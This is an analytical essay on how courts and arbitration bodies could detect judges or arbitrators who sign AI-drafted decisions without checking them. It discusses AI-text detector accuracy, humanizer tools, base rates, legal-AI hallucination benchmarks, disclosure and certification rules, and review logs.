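A misreading of the evidence is hard to detect and hard to attribute to AI. Suppose an award says that a witness admitted a shipment was late. She did say so on page 1,140 of the transcript, but 40 pages later she explained that the buyer had agreed to the new date. The losing party has to find both passages and persuade a court that the second one matters. Even then, the omission wouldn't prove that the arbitrator relied on AI. A tired human could have missed the second passage, or the arbitrator might have read both and not believed the explanation.

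| What the losing party finds | Evidence of an error | Evidence of AI use | Evidence that nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Conclusive, within minutes | Strong | Strong |
| An invented quotation from a real case | Conclusive, once someone reads the case | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |
| A real case that does not support the point | Often open to argument | Weak | Weak |
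| A plausible misreading of testimony | Open to argument, after days of reading | Almost none | Almost none |

Ordinary legal mistakes are poor evidence of AI use because people make them too. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test from July 2025, lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% on 200 legal research questions, while four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a trial in which law students using a legal AI tool produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI.

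The opposing side also has no wish to expose some errors. Hicks points out that AI mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the lawyer's own client. An opposing lawyer who notices one will probably say nothing, and the client may never find out.

### How well detectors work

If a decision has no obvious errors, its style may be the only sign of AI use. AI-text detectors are programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a passage. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of academic articles. They had an AI model polish each abstract or write a new one from the article, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detectors.

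| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| 2023–2025 abstracts polished by AI | 80% | 49% |
| New abstracts written by AI from 2023–2025 articles | 97% | 85% |
| All AI versions from 2023–2025, after the humanizer | 3% | 4% |

The first row is encouraging because nobody could have used ChatGPT before 2022. But with 306 abstracts in that group, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as about 1%. The flags in the second row are harder to interpret because some of those authors probably used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2% of the chemistry ones. The gap may reflect vocabulary, since detector scores were generally higher for text with many long or academic words, which judgments also contain. Or theologians may use AI more than chemists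 do.

The detectors in another study did worse. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested five detectors on 92 passages written by US federal agencies, AI rewrites of them, and humanized versions of the rewrites. They set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of the human passages as AI. The best, a general-purpose model called Jev that chooses between given answers, caught 73% of the AI rewrites and 57% of the humanized versions. The other four caught 4% to 8% of the rewrites and 5% to 20% of the humanized versions.

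Even Jev's results overstate its accuracy, because Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same passages they tested it on. When they instead flagged every passage that Jev scored as more likely AI than human, 24% of the human passages were wrongly flagged. They did not test Pangram or GPTZero, so the study does not contradict the low rate of false accusations in the older abstracts.

False accusations may also affect some groups more than others. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes an earlier study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged a large proportion of English exam essays by Chinese students as AI-written, but rarely flagged essays by native speakers. Current detectors may be fairer, but the risk matters in international arbitration, where many arbitrators write in a second language. Detectors are also less reliable when a text alternates between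 AI and human sentences or when a person has edited the AI's sentences, which is how many people would use AI to draft a decision.

Hiding AI use can create new errors. Wang and colleagues also examined 11 commercial humanizers. Each one changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted passage in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. None kept more than four of 15 quoted passages word for word, though some of the 15 were only sample phrases. An arbitrator who humanized an award could therefore misquote the contract, which the losing party could prove without a detector. To avoid this, the arbitrator would have to compare every quotation with its source.

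### How often a flag is right

The reliability of a flag depends on both the detector and how common AI-written decisions are. Suppose someone runs a detector on 1,000 decisions, and it catches 80% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | 200 of 1,000 are AI-written | 20 of 1,000 are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written decisions flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Other decisions flagged | 40 | 49 |
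| Flags that are right | 160 of 200 (80%) | 16 of 65 (25%) |

In the second column, three-quarters of the flags are wrong, although the detector is as good as in the first. The Quebec court applied the civil standard, which requires a party to show that AI use is more likely than not. A flag alone would meet that standard only in the first column, but a court would rarely know which column applied to its case.

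Humanizers make this worse. If everyone in the first column who used AI also used a humanizer that cut the detection rate to 4%, the detector would flag only eight AI-written decisions and the same 40 human-written ones. Five out of six flags would be wrong.

A losing party can also run the award through several detectors and tell the court only about the one that flagged it. If four detectors each wrongly flag 5% of human writing, and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will flag a human-written award. A court should therefore ask which other detectors the party tried.

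Detectors are more useful for estimating how common AI use is in a large group of documents. With the detector in the example,

share that is AI-written = (share flagged − 5%) ÷ 75%.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written decisions and 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 20% of all decisions, about 20% are AI-written, and if it flags 6.5%, about 2% are. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a study that used a statistical method of this general kind on peer reviews for AI conferences. The study estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text soon after ChatGPT's release. An arbitration body could use the same approach to estimate how much its arbitrators rely on AI, without accusing any of them. But it would need to know the detector's error rates on arbitral awards and keep measuring them as AI models change.

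### Careful overseers who use AI

Even a correct flag does not show that the overseer was careless. A judge might decide a case, write the reasons and use AI only to improve the prose. Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that AI had polished like this. Another judge might start from an AI draft and spend two days comparing it with the file. If 160 of the detector's 200 flags were correct, but 120 of those 160 people had checked their drafts properly, only 40 of the 200 people flagged would have used AI carelessly.

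Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector score cannot show how much of the analysis or effort came from the author. Comparing the final text with the AI's draft has a similar limitation. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) measured how much of each submission matched a chatbot's output word for word. A writer who pasted in the chatbot's first draft would get the same score as one who spent ten minutes improving the draft with the chatbot before pasting it.

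A judge who signs a law clerk's draft without reading it has been careless, but an AI detector won't reveal that carelessness if the clerk wrote the draft without AI.

The threat of detection may also encourage people to disguise their AI use more than to work diligently. Tabach had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned some of them that a detector would scan their work. Both groups submitted text copied almost entirely from the chatbot, and they did not differ on any feature Tabach measured. Outside readers picked the warned writers' pieces as human slightly more often, 54% of the time. The experiment was tiny. Being detected also had no consequences, so a real penalty might well have more effect.

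Penalties seem to have worked against plagiarism. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced detection software and penalties. But the easiest way to avoid a plagiarism flag may be to write the text oneself, whereas someone who wants to avoid an AI flag can run the draft through a humanizer and still not check it.

### Fewer invented cases

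The best current AI systems rarely invent legal sources when they can search for them. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, found that 13 proprietary models with a search tool invented almost no citations. Some small models that rarely or never used the tool invented around 20% of their citations. The test covered statutes, and case law may be harder.

Rates for commercial legal products are less clear. In an often-quoted Stanford study, tests in May 2024 found that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI research tool on 33%, counting misdescribed cases as well as invented ones. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study outdated and says that tools have become much better, though not error-free. It also says that LexisNexis no longer promises "hallucination-free" linked citations. One lawyer who had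 relied on that promise was fined $3,500.

Legal AI tools can still misdescribe real law. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the US states. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. The task is unusually difficult, and the products may have improved since. A specialised research tool scored 83%, or 92% after the researchers corrected the answer key. The government lawyers who compiled the key had missed some laws, and determining which answers were wrong took the researchers considerable work.

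Automated checkers have similar strengths and weaknesses. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations and asked AI models whether the source supported the claim. The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. They caught only 37% to 61% of wrong page numbers in court opinions, and often missed the others because they accepted any page on the right topic. The model that raised the fewest false alarms also missed the most wrong pages. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the system that caught the most errors found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page references.

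The newest models would probably do better on both tests. But a citation checker with access only to published law cannot tell whether an award misreads a witness's testimony, however good the checker becomes. It would also need the transcript and exhibits, which are often confidential in arbitration. The parties already have them and could ask an AI system to compare them with the award. That would make misreadings easier to find, but the parties would still have to persuade a court that a misreading was an error and that it mattered.

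Better drafting tools may therefore remove the visible errors first. In the following hypothetical example, reviewers catch 90% of made-up cases and 5% of misread evidence, and no draft has both problems.

| | Earlier tools | Better tools |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked AI drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with an invented case | 50 | 2 |
| Drafts with misread evidence | 50 | 25 |
| Drafts whose error is caught | 47.5 | about 3 |
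| Share of faulty drafts caught | 48% | 11% |

The parties are better off with the better tools because the number of faulty drafts falls from 100 to 27. But the chance of catching an overseer who signs without reading also falls, from almost 5% to about 0.3%. The expected penalty therefore falls about 16-fold, while faulty drafts fall less than fourfold.

Finding an invented case also prompts reviewers to check the rest of a decision more closely. Once invented cases disappear, reviewers may also miss serious misreadings elsewhere in a decision. Planted errors could replace that warning sign, but only someone inside the court or firm can plant them.

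### Disclosure and certification rules

A disclosure rule avoids relying on detection by requiring people to say that they used AI, while a certification rule requires them to promise that they checked the result. Some US courts require disclosure, but several recent measures focus on checking. According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filings must include a verification that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Demir describes a Texas proposal under which anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurate.

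A certification rule can be enforced without proving that AI was used. A lawyer who certifies having checked the citations without opening the cited cases has made a false statement, whether or not AI wrote the brief. But signatures have not been enough so far, since every lawyer sanctioned under Rule 11 for signing a brief with fake cases had certified, by signing, that they made a reasonable inquiry. A more specific certification may help if some of those lawyers did not understand what they had to do. These rules mostly cover legal authorities, where errors are already easiest to find, and do much less to prevent misread evidence.

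Arbitration has relied more on guidance. Pashaeva (2025), in *AI and Exceeding Power*, reports that by mid-2025 professional bodies, including the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators and the American Arbitration Association, had issued guidance on arbitrators' use of AI. The International Chamber of Commerce and several other major institutions still had no binding rules in October 2025. Pashaeva suggests that parties put AI clauses in their arbitration agreements and that arbitrators disclose their use of AI.

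The EU AI Act may eventually go further. It classifies AI as high-risk when it helps courts interpret facts or law, or is used similarly in arbitration, so people would have a right to know about such use once the duties for high-risk AI apply. But Pashaeva notes that it is unclear how often arbitrators would count as deployers under the Act.

Compliance with disclosure rules is hard to measure because nobody can directly count the people who used AI and didn't disclose it. A detector could help by estimating the share of AI-written documents in a group. If it suggested that 20% of a tribunal's decisions were AI-written, and 2% came with a disclosure, about nine in ten of the decisions that needed a disclosure would lack one, though the tribunal wouldn't know which.

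### The cost of being open

People who use AI have a reason not to disclose it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of perceived legitimacy. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes another study in which readers trusted a text just as much when its label mentioned AI, but thought its creator less qualified and less hard-working. A judge or arbitrator would particularly want to avoid giving that impression.

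The amount of detail in a disclosure may matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news articles, detailed disclosures of AI use reduced trust on the main measures, but one-line disclosures did not. Readers still tended to say they wanted the details, at least on request. If litigants react the same way, arbitrators will prefer a brief note that they "used AI tools", from which a challenger could learn almost nothing about whether the arbitrator read the file. None of these studies tested litigants, who might care more about the outcome than about how the arbitrator reached it.

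Suppose disclosing AI use costs an arbitrator $5,000 in future work, and being caught hiding it costs $100,000. An arbitrator who considered only the money would hide it if the chance of being caught were below 5%. A heavier penalty for concealment would lower that threshold, but courts would have to be very confident in their evidence of AI use before imposing it, and detectors cannot provide that confidence.

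A uniform rule might make it less damaging for arbitrators to be honest about using AI. If every award had to state how the arbitrator used AI and checked its output, disclosure would no longer single out the unusually candid. This works only if people believe most arbitrators are telling the truth.

### Records of checking

Better evidence of diligence comes from records made while the overseer was working. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work. But these records are hard for a challenger to obtain. In the United States, litigants generally cannot question a judge about how they reached a decision, and can question an official only with strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour. Arbitrators' deliberations are usually confidential, and legal privilege often protects lawyers' drafts. A challenger may therefore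 need evidence of carelessness before they can get the records that would show it.

There are good reasons for this secrecy. Judges and arbitrators need to be able to change their minds, and an early draft might reveal which member of a panel had doubts. If losing parties could demand every draft, many would do so in the hope of finding something embarrassing. An arbitration body could instead keep the records and let one neutral person inspect them. That person might report only whether the arbitrator had opened the main exhibits before signing. The body could also pick some records at random for inspection.

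Even someone with full access would have to interpret the records cautiously.

| Record | What could suggest carelessness | How someone could satisfy it without care |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history | No changes to a draft with obvious errors | Change some wording |
| Time log | A long decision approved within a minute | Leave the file open during lunch |
| List of documents opened | Key evidence never opened | Click through every page |
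| Override rate | No AI recommendation ever rejected | Reject a few at random |
| Signed checklist | Missing entries | Tick every box at the end |

Override rates are especially easy to misread. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. A careful official rejects 40 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects ten good ones. A colleague rejects every twentieth recommendation without reading any. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the colleague catches only two or three of the 50 errors on average. A reviewer can tell them apart only by examining which recommendations each rejected.

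These records are better evidence that an official skipped a check than that the official did it carefully. An official who approved 300 benefit refusals in an hour spent an average of at most 12 seconds on each, so could not have read the paper files during that time. The reviewer still has to rule out innocent explanations, such as the official having read the files the day before. Even 20 minutes per case would not show that an official had read the files.

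Faking a record takes some effort and turns carelessness into deception, which courts have punished more severely. An overseer who has to open every exhibit to fake a record may decide to read a few. But if an employer rewards long review times or high override rates, overseers will learn to produce them.

Records also have to last until someone needs them. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, once it applies, will often be long enough for a challenge to an arbitral award. But a patient whose radiologist approved a faulty AI reading may not discover the missed tumour until a year later. By then, the hospital could lawfully have deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep the log longer.
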